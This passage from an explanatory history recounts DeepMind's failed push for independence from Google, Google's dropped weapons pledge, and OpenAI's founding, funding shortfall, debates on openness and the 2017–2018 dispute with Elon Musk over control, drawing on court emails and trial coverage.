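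DeepMind also had no obvious way to pay for its independence. In 2017 it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million. By 2019 its annual loss had reached £477 million. With no shares to sell, DeepMind would still have depended on Google, as a customer or something like a donor. Google told the founders that a nonprofit structure made no sense after the money it had put in, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, an article in The Verge. The founders had given up ownership in exchange for that money, and it is hard to see what they could have offered Google to get ownership back.

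They also lost their best-placed ally when Page stepped down as head of Alphabet in December 2019. In April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would now review DeepMind's research and its uses. In her report, Olson identified this board as Google's Advanced Technology Review Council but did not explain what had happened to the board from the 2014 sale. If the accounts of both boards are right, Google moved from accepting outside control of DeepMind's most important technology to having its own executives review it.

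A DeepMind spokesperson confirmed part of the story, telling The Verge that the company had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" and still had operational autonomy and Alphabet's full support. But the words "within the Alphabet group" suggest something more modest than a company without owners, and the spokesperson did not mention a nonprofit.

### Suleyman's departure and the merger with Google Brain

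Suleyman had left DeepMind before the talks ended. In December 2019 he announced he was moving to Google, where he became a vice-president for AI products and policy, according to his World Economic Forum profile. He joined the investment firm Greylock in 2022 and then co-founded Inflection AI, a consumer software company.

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as Google's latest effort not to fall behind. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told staff that progress was exponential and that the changes would help them build more capable systems safely and responsibly. In 2026 he gave Fortune a more practical reason. He had sold DeepMind to get access to Google's compute,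 but he said that even Google did not have enough for two separate projects at the frontier.

The merger gave Hassabis more power inside Google because he became head of the combined group, but the group's work was much closer to Google's business. He called the group the "engine room" of the company and said he was proud of speeding up product releases. In its accounts for 2024, DeepMind describes its business as providing research and development to other companies in its corporate group.

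Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August 2026 to become chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He said he wanted time to think about the big picture. Google did not appoint another chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations from California and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Fortune (2026).

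### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's public promise not to build AI for weapons came from a dispute among its staff. The company had been helping the US military analyse drone footage in a programme called Project Maven. In April 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition asking Pichai to cancel the work, and dozens resigned the following month (Kelleher, 2018, *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*).

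That June, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. The limit on weapons was open to interpretation, because software that analyses drone footage can help someone choose a target even if its main purpose is not to injure people.

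Google removed the list in February 2025. It was still online on 30 January, according to Jewish World Review. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, gave the company's reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people used, and that governments and international bodies had since published common standards for it. They also cited a global competition for leadership in AI. They thought democracies should lead, and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments on AI that "supports national security".

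They did not mention weapons or surveillance in the post. When reporters asked about the missing passage, a Google spokesperson sent them a link to the post (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). TechCentral's opinion piece *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on AI* (2025) accused the company of abandoning one of its most important ethical positions.

The argument about democracies is serious, because a company that refuses all weapons work cannot help a democratic government defend itself with AI. The argument about common standards is weaker. Google's example was the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, which is voluntary and doesn't forbid any use of AI.

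Google still says it will respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and check whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. Under the 2018 principles, employees who discovered a weapons project could show that it broke a published rule. They would now have to persuade Google's managers that the managers had misjudged its benefits and risks.

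## The founding of OpenAI, 2015 and 2016

OpenAI began because Sam Altman and Elon Musk did not want Google to build AGI first. Altman was president of Y Combinator (YC), which invests in start-ups and trains their founders. Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX, and had worried about AI since his talks with Hassabis. In December 2015 they and their co-founders launched OpenAI as a nonprofit, with $1 billion in pledges and a plan to share its research. Emails from Musk's later lawsuit show that he doubted the nonprofit structure before the launch, and that within a month after it he agreed with OpenAI's research director that the lab should become less open as it got closer to AGI.

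### Altman's proposal to Musk

On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that YC start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and the staff would earn "startup-like compensation" if the project worked. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. Their messages appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

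In June Altman sent a fuller plan. The lab would start with seven to ten people, treat safety as a "first-class requirement" and try to create the first general AI. It would use that AI to give individuals more power, because Altman thought a future with widely distributed AI seemed safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it was unclear what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

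Altman's argument works only if the new lab would behave better than Google and would not make Google move faster. Anyone who trusts himself more than the current leader can make the same argument, and each lab founded on it adds another competitor. The founders saw themselves as competing. On launch day Musk told the staff that other organisations outgunned them "by a ridiculous margin". Two months later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". DeepMind's founders had a similar fear about Google.

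### The choice of a nonprofit

On 20 November 2015 Altman sent Musk a plan for a Delaware nonprofit called YC AI. Its first directors would be Altman, Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine-learning researcher at Google, and they would elect two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied within two hours that the lab should be independent of YC. He also thought the structure "doesn't seem optimal" and that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary American company with shareholders.

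Musk objected to Altman's plan to pay researchers a salary from the nonprofit and give them stock in the start-ups that YC funded. Altman saw an advantage in this, because nobody's wealth would depend on what they built at the lab. Musk thought the mixture "muddies the alignment of incentives", presumably because the staff could get rich from companies unrelated to their work. In an ordinary company, they could have owned part of the lab itself. Musk did not explain whether the company or the nonprofit would own the technology, or whether either would control the other. Those details would have mattered a great deal, because a company set up alongside a charity may have no obligations to it.

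Musk doesn't seem to have pressed the point. On 8 December he sent Altman his own draft of the announcement's opening, in which he called OpenAI a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". PBS reported that OpenAI's lawyer questioned him about his 2015 emails at the trial in 2026. The November email shows that Musk was not attached to a pure nonprofit at the start. It is weaker evidence that he would have accepted a later change, because he wrote it before he had given any money and before OpenAI had publicly described itself.

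OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that the founders chose a charity because they believed it would serve the mission best. The emails suggest the charity status also helped them recruit. Three days before the launch, Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. On the morning of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone he had hired. He told Musk that the recruits felt great and were saying DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side.

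### Hiring researchers without stock

A nonprofit has no shares, so OpenAI paid its researchers in cash and in other companies' stock. Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, made the offers. In November 2015 he offered $175,000 a year, plus 0.25% of each "batch" of start-ups that YC funded while the recruit was at OpenAI. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers. By February 2016 it was offering newcomers $175,000 and a typical bonus of $125,000, which they could take as stock in YC or SpaceX. Brockman estimated that a bonus taken in YC stock might be worth about $750,000 eight years later, when the owner could sell it.

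Larger companies still paid much more. According to Brockman, Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founding members, about $1.25 million a year. Ian Goodfellow, whom OpenAI was trying to hire from Google, was getting $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock. When Brockman asked whether he should hold firm on pay with candidates like these, Musk told him to offer more, because without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

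OpenAI had 52 employees in 2016 and spent about $7 million on them. The average, about $135,000, is well below the salaries in Brockman's emails, probably because many of them joined partway through the year.

At the trial, David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, said that people at nonprofits usually work for less than they could earn elsewhere because they understand that the mission is the goal. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* contrasts this with OpenAI's founders, who seemed to accept that the mission alone would never attract the best people in Silicon Valley. The emails partly support both views, since several researchers took large pay cuts to join, but the founders did not trust the mission to keep them and raised salaries whenever a rival threatened.

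### Three founding documents

OpenAI set out its aims in three documents during its first year. It filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015 and published its announcement three days later (OpenAI, 2015). In September 2016 it applied to the IRS, the federal tax agency, for recognition as a charity. The certificate is attached to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which the lab filed with California's attorney general. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* describes the tax application.

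| | Certificate | Announcement | Tax application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To "provide funding for research, development and distribution" of AI technology | To advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole | The same as in the announcement |
| Sharing | Will "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" | Researchers "strongly encouraged" to publish; any patents shared with the world | Research free to the public; software under open-source licences; OpenAI keeps ownership of its intellectual property |
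| Profit | No private gain for anyone | Value for everyone, not for shareholders | No plans for commercial products or for joint ventures with for-profit companies |

Only the certificate governs the organisation, and its strictest terms concern money. It dedicates OpenAI's property "irrevocably" to the stated purposes, and no part of the income or assets may ever benefit a private person. If OpenAI closes, its remaining assets must go to another charity or a government.

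The open-source clause is much weaker. OpenAI must only "seek" to open its technology, and only "when applicable", which the certificate leaves OpenAI to decide. The purpose clause does not mention AGI, safety or humanity. The directors could also change the wording without outside approval, because under the bylaws they are the organisation's only members, and the members vote on amendments to the certificate. By 2020 they had removed the reference to open source, as OpenAI (2025) acknowledged in a court filing.

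The announcement probably created no legal duties by itself, because it encouraged researchers to publish but didn't promise that they would. It is more useful as evidence of what donors thought they were funding. The tax application is more specific, but it only describes plans. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, said that OpenAI's plans could change later as long as it reported the changes on its annual tax returns, which it did. OpenAI therefore had to tell the IRS honestly what it was doing, but had much less of a duty to keep doing what it had first described. The IRS granted the exemption in November 2016 and backdated it to the day of incorporation.

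Musk later said he had given money on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. None of the three documents records an agreement with him, and the bylaws gave OpenAI "complete control and discretion" over contributions unless its board decided otherwise. But his conditions matched what OpenAI was telling the public about itself, so he had little reason to write them down. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found enough evidence on both sides to require a trial (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*).

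### The $1 billion and the money that arrived

The founders seem to have planned to announce $100 million in funding. On 22 November 2015, Musk told Brockman that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. He wanted to announce $1 billion, assured Brockman, "This is real", and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide.

At its launch, OpenAI named its donors as Altman, Brockman, Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston of YC, Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology company Infosys and YC's research arm. Together they had "committed $1 billion", although OpenAI expected to spend only a "tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. Electronic Design's *Technologists commit $1 billion to nonprofit OpenAI* quotes The Wall Street Journal's observation that several of these funders had business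 interests in AI and that it was unclear how OpenAI would fit with them.

OpenAI received about 13% of the money pledged. According to OpenAI, its tax filings show contributions of about $133.2 million from 2016 to 2020. TechStory reports that donations in 2021 were just $3,066 and that YC's research arm never gave anything. The announcement gave no timetable and didn't state how much each donor would give, so it is hard to say that any particular donor broke a promise. The shortfall still hurt OpenAI. According to TechYes' *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017*, Altman testified that OpenAI tried to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under half. OpenAI's major donors included Hoffman's foundation, Moskovitz's Good Ventures and Alameda Research, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

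Musk tweeted in March 2023 that he had donated about $100 million to OpenAI, Fortune (2023) reported, but later that year he told CNBC that it was "some number on the order of $50 million". The news site TechCrunch then went through the filings and could trace only $15 million to him, according to The Tribune. This is probably because he gave much of the money through intermediaries. At first he gave to YC's charity, which collected donations while OpenAI waited for its tax exemption. He later used donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a separate charity that legally owns the money and usually sends it where the donor suggests.

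Two figures for Musk's donations to OpenAI have been in use since the lawsuit. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* put them at over $44 million in March 2025, before the parties had finished exchanging evidence. The January 2026 ruling puts them at about $38 million, including about $12.7 million for rent on OpenAI's offices until September 2020. The remaining $25 million or so equals five of the $5 million quarterly payments that Musk made until he stopped them in 2017. Musk testified to the same $38 million total, while conceding, "I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars", according to TechYes' *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026). He said that he gave less because he had lost faith in the mission.

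The $38 million figure is better supported, since it rests on payment records and Musk's own testimony. The $44 million figure looks like an earlier estimate that stayed in circulation, and Philanthropy Roundtable's *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* still used it after the verdict. It is unclear what the extra $6 million was. Musk also contends that his $38 million was roughly 60% of OpenAI's early funding, according to New India Abroad. It is 29% of the $133.2 million, so "early" must mean the first two or three years.

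In September 2016, Microsoft offered to supply OpenAI with $60 million of compute over three years for $10 million, a discount worth more than all of Musk's gifts. The draft terms required OpenAI to "evangelize" Microsoft's products to other researchers and developers. Musk wrote that this made him feel nauseous, and he approved the deal only after Microsoft dropped the condition. Although OpenAI had no need to make money, within a year of its launch it was relying on a large technology company for some of its most expensive equipment.

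### How open OpenAI should be

Altman told Musk in June 2015 that they would have an "ongoing conversation" about which work to open-source. After the launch, both men gave interviews praising open-source AI. On 2 January 2016 an acquaintance of Musk's, whose name is redacted in the published email, wrote to him to object that openness would not magically solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. The email linked to "Should AI Be Open?", a post on the blog Slate Star Codex. Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders.

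Sutskever, by then OpenAI's research director, replied within the hour. He understood the critics to be worried about a hard takeoff, the sudden self-improvement that Goertzel and the Singularity Institute had argued over in 2010. If safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. Sutskever agreed, and wrote that as they got closer to building AI it would "make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". For the time being he favoured sharing everything, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

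The founders also had a more principled argument for openness. When a Wired magazine fact checker asked about it in March 2016, Brockman proposed to answer that many agents with similar abilities "could keep any one bad actor in check". Musk approved the answer. A month later, Musk wrote that he and his co-founders had created OpenAI to ensure that no single company or person controlled AI.

This argument depends on how quickly AI improves. If progress is gradual, a dangerous system will face others nearly as capable. In a hard takeoff, the first system to improve itself may leave all the others behind, and its developer could easily be one that skipped the safety work. In either case, publishing the code doesn't spread power very far if only a few organisations can afford the computers to run it.

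OpenAI gave the public some notice that openness had limits. Its announcement originally called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the text reproduced that day in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015). The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". Brockman also warned in Wired that it might be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately. Yet eight months after Sutskever's email, OpenAI told the IRS that regularly sharing its research with the public was "central to the mission". In the passages that ABC News quotes, OpenAI did not mention sharing less later.

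At the trial, Musk testified that he had come up with the name OpenAI and that it "means open source". His "Yup" makes it hard to believe he always expected OpenAI to publish everything. But he was agreeing to secrecy for safety as AGI approached, which is different from agreeing that OpenAI could keep its work secret to sell it.

Sutskever did not suggest how the founders would know when to become less open, or who would decide. Altman's plan of November 2015 had required the board's consent to release anything dangerous, but the bylaws that OpenAI adopted on 4 January 2016, two days after Sutskever's email, contain no such rule. The board could still decide these questions under its general powers, but the bylaws did not require the staff to consult it.

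## The dispute over control of OpenAI and Musk's departure, 2017 and 2018

In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, a quarter of its expenses. DeepMind's total expenses that year were $442 million, about fourteen times OpenAI's. By the summer OpenAI's founders, including Musk, had concluded that donations would never let them catch up. They began to plan a for-profit company but fell out over who would control it. In September Musk told the others to stay a nonprofit or start something of their own. He later pressed them to join Tesla, and in February 2018 he resigned from the board. Musk says the other founders promised him a charity and deceived him, while OpenAI says he wanted the company for himself.

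### Why donations looked too small

In June 2017 Sutskever told Musk he thought a competitive lab now needed 10 to 100 times as many processors as before. He explained that extra machines had previously let a lab run more experiments at once but not run one big experiment much faster, so a university could keep up with Google. Researchers had since learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of processors. In July he added that breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment ran longer, researchers lost track of their work, and if it finished sooner, they built a bigger model. On this view, the speed of a lab's hardware limited what it could discover. Both messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

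OpenAI had 600 GPUs, the chips that labs use to train AI. Sutskever guessed that Google Brain had about 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $18 million to buy and run over the next year. Donors might have covered that, but he expected the hardware bill to grow exponentially and thought AGI might require up to $10 billion of hardware. That estimate was optimistic, since OpenAI plans to spend five times as much on compute in 2026 alone.

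Donors were giving on a much smaller scale. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's grant-maker, had recommended $10 million a year for three years (*OpenAI — General Support*, 2017). Musk was giving $5 million a quarter. At those rates the two supplied about $30 million a year, almost all of OpenAI's budget. OpenAI wanted to grow from 55 people to 200 by January 2020, while DeepMind already had about 700 and had nearly doubled its staff costs in a year, Business Insider reported.

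Musk had come to the same conclusion by 13 July. That day Brockman told Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and was his liaison to OpenAI, that Musk thought a nonprofit had definitely been the right structure early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. They had also been discussing a merger with Cerebras, a start-up that designed AI chips. A week later Sutskever's regular update to Musk listed "Designing the for-profit structure" among the coming tasks.

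On 21 July Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plans for AI and suggested it might be another reason to change course. Brockman replied with a timetable in which OpenAI would remain a nonprofit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit company for research and hardware in 2018, and turn into a government project at some unknown date. On 11 August Musk wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step and that "This is the triggering event". He probably meant that OpenAI's program had beaten a professional player of the video game Dota 2.

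### The control Musk asked for

The founders then had to settle who would own and run the new company. Zilis discussed this with Brockman and Sutskever over a weekend and sent Musk her notes on 28 August. The two men's one fixed demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They could accept near-full control for Musk during the first two or three years if he gave the company five to ten hours a week, but wanted him to have less control if he gave it less time. Brockman's instinct was to split the shares equally, though by the end Zilis thought he and Sutskever would each settle for a little more than a tenth of Musk's stake. They wanted to raise between $200 million and $1 billion at the start, because the data centre alone would cost $100 million. Musk replied seven minutes later that this was very annoying and that she should encourage them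 to go and start a company.

At the trial in 2026, Brockman described a meeting in late August 2017, which may have come before or after this exchange. The meeting began well. Musk had recently given Teslas to some of OpenAI's people, and Sutskever had a painting of a Tesla to give him in return. Brockman thought the cars were meant to win the co-founders' favor while Musk and Altman competed for their support, according to *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*. According to the testimony reported in Cyprus Mail's *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonise Mars* (2026), Musk said that his business experience entitled him to a majority stake, that he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars, and that he would decide when to give up control.

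Brockman and Sutskever offered to share control, because they thought Musk's terms amounted to a "dictatorship" over the development of AI. Musk thought about it for several minutes and said, "I decline." Brockman testified that Musk then came around the table so fast that he thought Musk would hit him. Musk picked up a painting, asked when Brockman and Sutskever would leave OpenAI, and said he would withhold his money. *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me* reports that Zilis called that night to say that it was not over.

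Nearly all of this comes from Brockman, who gave his account nine years later, when he held a stake in OpenAI worth almost $30 billion. But his account of Musk's demands has other support. On 4 September 2017, Brockman told Zilis that Musk had sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50% to 60% of the shares. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*, which covers Musk's own testimony, also reports that the founders considered giving Musk a majority interest and almost complete control.

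Musk set out his terms for the board in an email on 13 September. He would appoint four directors, and Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would together appoint three. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 or 16 people, and at 16 his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, the least he was comfortable with. But adding a director would require the consent of all but one of the existing directors. Any two could block a newcomer, so Musk's appointees could have kept their majority for as long as he liked.

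### Brockman and Sutskever refuse

A week later, Brockman and Sutskever were about to make a final commitment when they decided they had made a mistake. On 20 September they emailed Musk and Altman under the heading "Honest Thoughts". They said they wanted to work with Musk so much that they would give up shares and personal control and let him fire them easily, but that the planned structure gave him a way to end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want this, but he had insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know he was in charge. They feared he would find reasons to keep control as AGI got closer.

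Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that their power to leave would protect them. They answered that once the company was on track to build AGI, it would matter far more than any individual in it. They also reminded him that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which both he and they feared Hassabis could create. They argued that it therefore made no sense to design a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. The same objection would apply to a company under Altman's sole control.

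They also had doubts about Altman, the only other candidate to lead the company. They wrote that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed and that they could not fully trust his judgement. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of making money in two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control.

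Musk replied nine minutes later that they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was a fool who was paying for them to create a start-up. Within the hour he added that this was not an ultimatum to accept his earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table".

The next morning Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever would also like to continue with the nonprofit, and knew they would have to guarantee not to go off and do something else. She added that Altman was taking ten days away to decide how much he could trust them. According to her notes, Karnofsky had disliked the move to a for-profit and might offer more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman had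 mentioned $100 million, but Karnofsky had made no firm promise.

*The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI's reply to Musk's lawyers, says that in early October Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever what Musk meant by commitment: two more board seats, a promise from them not to quit for a certain period, and a promise not to recruit OpenAI's staff if they left. They considered these terms but never agreed to them. They asked Zilis whether a for-profit with Musk was still possible, and she said he had told her it could be, but not for six to nine months. If this account is accurate, Musk had not ruled out a for-profit even after the ultimatum.

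### Brockman's journal

Brockman kept private notes throughout these months, part diary and part minutes. Musk's lawyers obtained them for the lawsuit, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers quoted them in her January 2026 order, which FindLaw reproduces. Brockman and the other founders used "b-corp" to mean a public benefit corporation.

| Date | What was happening | What Brockman wrote |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | He was deciding whether to accept Musk's terms for the company | "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" |
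| 6 November 2017 | He had discussed OpenAI's future with Sutskever | "we truly want the b-corp"; they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they switched within three months "then it was a lie" |
| 6 November 2017 | He was thinking about how Musk would react | "can't see us turning this into a for-profit without a very nasty fight" |
| 6 November 2017 | He and Sutskever had met Musk | "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him"; to convert without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt" |
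| Days later | He was writing under the heading "our plan" | "it would be nice to be making the billions"; "maybe we should flip to a for profit" |

News reports disagree about some of these dates. Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) dates the "$1B" entry to 21 August 2018. That can't be right, because Musk had left the board six months earlier and Brockman no longer had any terms of his to consider. *What Will Take Me To $1B?* (Atkins, 2026) places it just days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. The court order dates it to September 2017. In the same entry, Brockman complained that accepting Musk's terms would ruin "the economics", and Musk withdrew those terms on 20 September, before anyone gave him the assurances. Brockman therefore probably wrote the entry while Musk himself was still planning a for-profit. The entry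 shows that Brockman wanted to be rich, but is poor evidence that he was lying about the nonprofit.

The November entries are more damaging, and reporters have also distorted them. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) moves the "nasty fight" line to the later entry about making billions, which makes it look like part of a settled plan. The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* is more inaccurate, quoting Brockman as calling the nonprofit commitment "a lie". He wrote that it would be a lie to say they were committed if they became a b-corp three months later.

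In the longer extract that OpenAI published, Brockman went on to work out what they could say instead, which was that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. OpenAI takes this as evidence that he was trying not to deceive Musk. That is a fair reading of the passage, but it fits less well with what he wrote next. He wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him" about still wanting a for-profit without him.

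Brockman and Sutskever then told Musk they wanted to get more results and raise money within the nonprofit. This was true, but it left out their preference for a b-corp, unless they told him separately. OpenAI says the preference was no secret and the two men shared their thinking with Musk and his staff. Gonzalez Rogers thought the notes "could be read to suggest" that Brockman intended to deceive, in a passage quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. She was deciding whether a jury should hear the case, so she did not have to decide whether he did.

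### Fundraising, and the proposal to join Tesla

OpenAI says that by the November meeting Musk had begun to argue that OpenAI should merge into Tesla, and that he had called the failure of the for-profit a happy accident because it could never have raised enough money. Sutskever did not want Tesla to be the only strategy. Brockman wrote that they would have preferred the b-corp but preferred the nonprofit to Tesla. Brockman and Sutskever had already told Musk in September, during a discussion of Cerebras, that Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not match OpenAI's mission.

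Musk told them at the meeting that he had not expected to provide 70% of OpenAI's cash and that some of the donors named on its website had given nothing. He said anyone who heard that they needed $10 billion would "run to the hills". Still, he encouraged them to try, and offered to give up part of his title if that would attract a donor. They thought they needed up to $150 million for 2018.

They also considered an initial coin offering (ICO), in which an organisation raises money by selling a new digital currency. OpenAI says that in mid-January 2018 Musk agreed to an ICO that was meant to raise $10 billion and would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. On 21 January Altman warned him that some of the safety team had serious concerns about it. Ten days later Musk wrote that he would not support the ICO because it would destroy OpenAI's credibility.

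In the same email he said that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He was reacting to a chart from Andrej Karpathy, which showed that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading AI conference, while the top universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. Karpathy was one of OpenAI's first researchers, and Musk had recruited him to Tesla after Karpathy, Brockman, Sutskever and a colleague spent part of early 2017 helping with its self-driving software. The only ways forward Musk saw were a major expansion of OpenAI, a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, or perhaps both. He said that if nothing changed, he would cut his involvement to almost nothing.

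Brockman replied that evening in favour of expanding OpenAI. He reported that the people they had approached had an appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". But he wrote that OpenAI's biggest tool was "the moral high ground" and that they had to try their best to remain a nonprofit to keep it.

An hour later, Karpathy suggested that OpenAI should "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". He thought OpenAI was burning money and could not compete with Google on its current funding, and that publishing its research might make this worse by giving Google free ideas. He also thought that building a product from scratch would distract the researchers and that outside investors might push them in the wrong direction. Tesla already had a car with a computer and an internet connection. If OpenAI helped it achieve full self-driving in two or three years, extra sales could pay for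 AI research on the necessary scale. He could see no other way to reach Google's level of funding within a decade. Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever on 1 February, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right".

OpenAI did need far more money than donors would give, as Karpathy said, but his claim that only Tesla could provide it was wrong, since OpenAI has raised more than $100 billion from investors. Joining Tesla would also have revived the problem Brockman and Sutskever had raised in September, because Musk ran Tesla and would have been in charge of the combined effort.

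OpenAI did not join Tesla, and Musk resigned as a director. The court order dates his resignation to 20 February 2018, and OpenAI (2025) dates it to 21 February. He seems to have left the paperwork until later, since on 25 March Zilis reminded him that he was technically still a director and suggested a one-line email with the date of 20 February. Musk agreed to keep donating and advising, and over the next three years he paid just under $10 million for OpenAI's offices.

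### Was Musk deceived?

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's summary of his complaint, Musk alleges that Altman and Brockman pretended to share his worries about the AI industry to get his money, knowing that he gave it for charitable use. The best evidence for him is an exchange in September 2017, when he told his co-founders that they were free to leave and start a company, and they said they wanted to stay with the nonprofit. Six weeks later, Brockman privately wrote that he and Sutskever truly wanted a b-corp.

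The assurances were weaker than a promise, though. Altman said he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit and the others said they would like to continue with it, but nobody said for how long. Zilis told Musk they still had to provide a guarantee, and OpenAI says they never accepted his terms for one. Musk apparently didn't think he had the commitment he had asked for, because he never resumed his quarterly payments. Those payments made up roughly $25 million of his $38 million and had already stopped, so the assurances could have influenced only the rent he paid afterwards. For the earlier money, he has to rely on what OpenAI said at its founding.

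Musk's claim that he always wanted a charity is harder to defend. His lawyers told the court that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavour, and the judge's order includes a similar statement. The phrase comes from Brockman's notes of a call in September 2017. In the fuller version that OpenAI published, Musk asked how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor". The new entity would be a b-corp or an ordinary company, and he added that the nonprofit should still exist in some form. OpenAI chose which notes to publish, but they agree with Musk's emails about shares and board seats. Law360 reported that in March 2025 the judge had also mentioned evidence that Musk considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit.

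The evidence supports OpenAI's claim that Musk wanted a for-profit under his control. Its claim that he left because the others refused him is only partly right. He stayed for five months after the refusal, encouraged them to raise donations, and said he despaired of OpenAI because of Google's lead. They refused him again, over Tesla, much closer to his departure. His interest in a for-profit also doesn't show that he would have agreed to one without him. Brockman understood the difference when he wrote that it would be wrong to steal the nonprofit from Musk. OpenAI also overstates its case in saying that "No one ever lied to Elon". It can't know that every assurance was sincere, and Brockman expected Musk to have a fair complaint about their honesty.

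Zilis worked for Musk, later joined OpenAI's board, and is the mother of four of his children. Roytburg reported as the trial opened that Musk's lawyers would use her testimony to support his account of the early commitments to a nonprofit, while OpenAI's lawyers were expected to argue that she had passed him information as a director. Her emails from the time give each side some support. In September 2017 she relayed the assurances to Musk, which supports his account. In March and April 2018, before she joined the board, she told him that Altman was planning to take outside investment with a limit on the return, an early version of the company OpenAI created in 2019. Musk therefore had warning of a for-profit within weeks of leaving, even if he didn't know the details.

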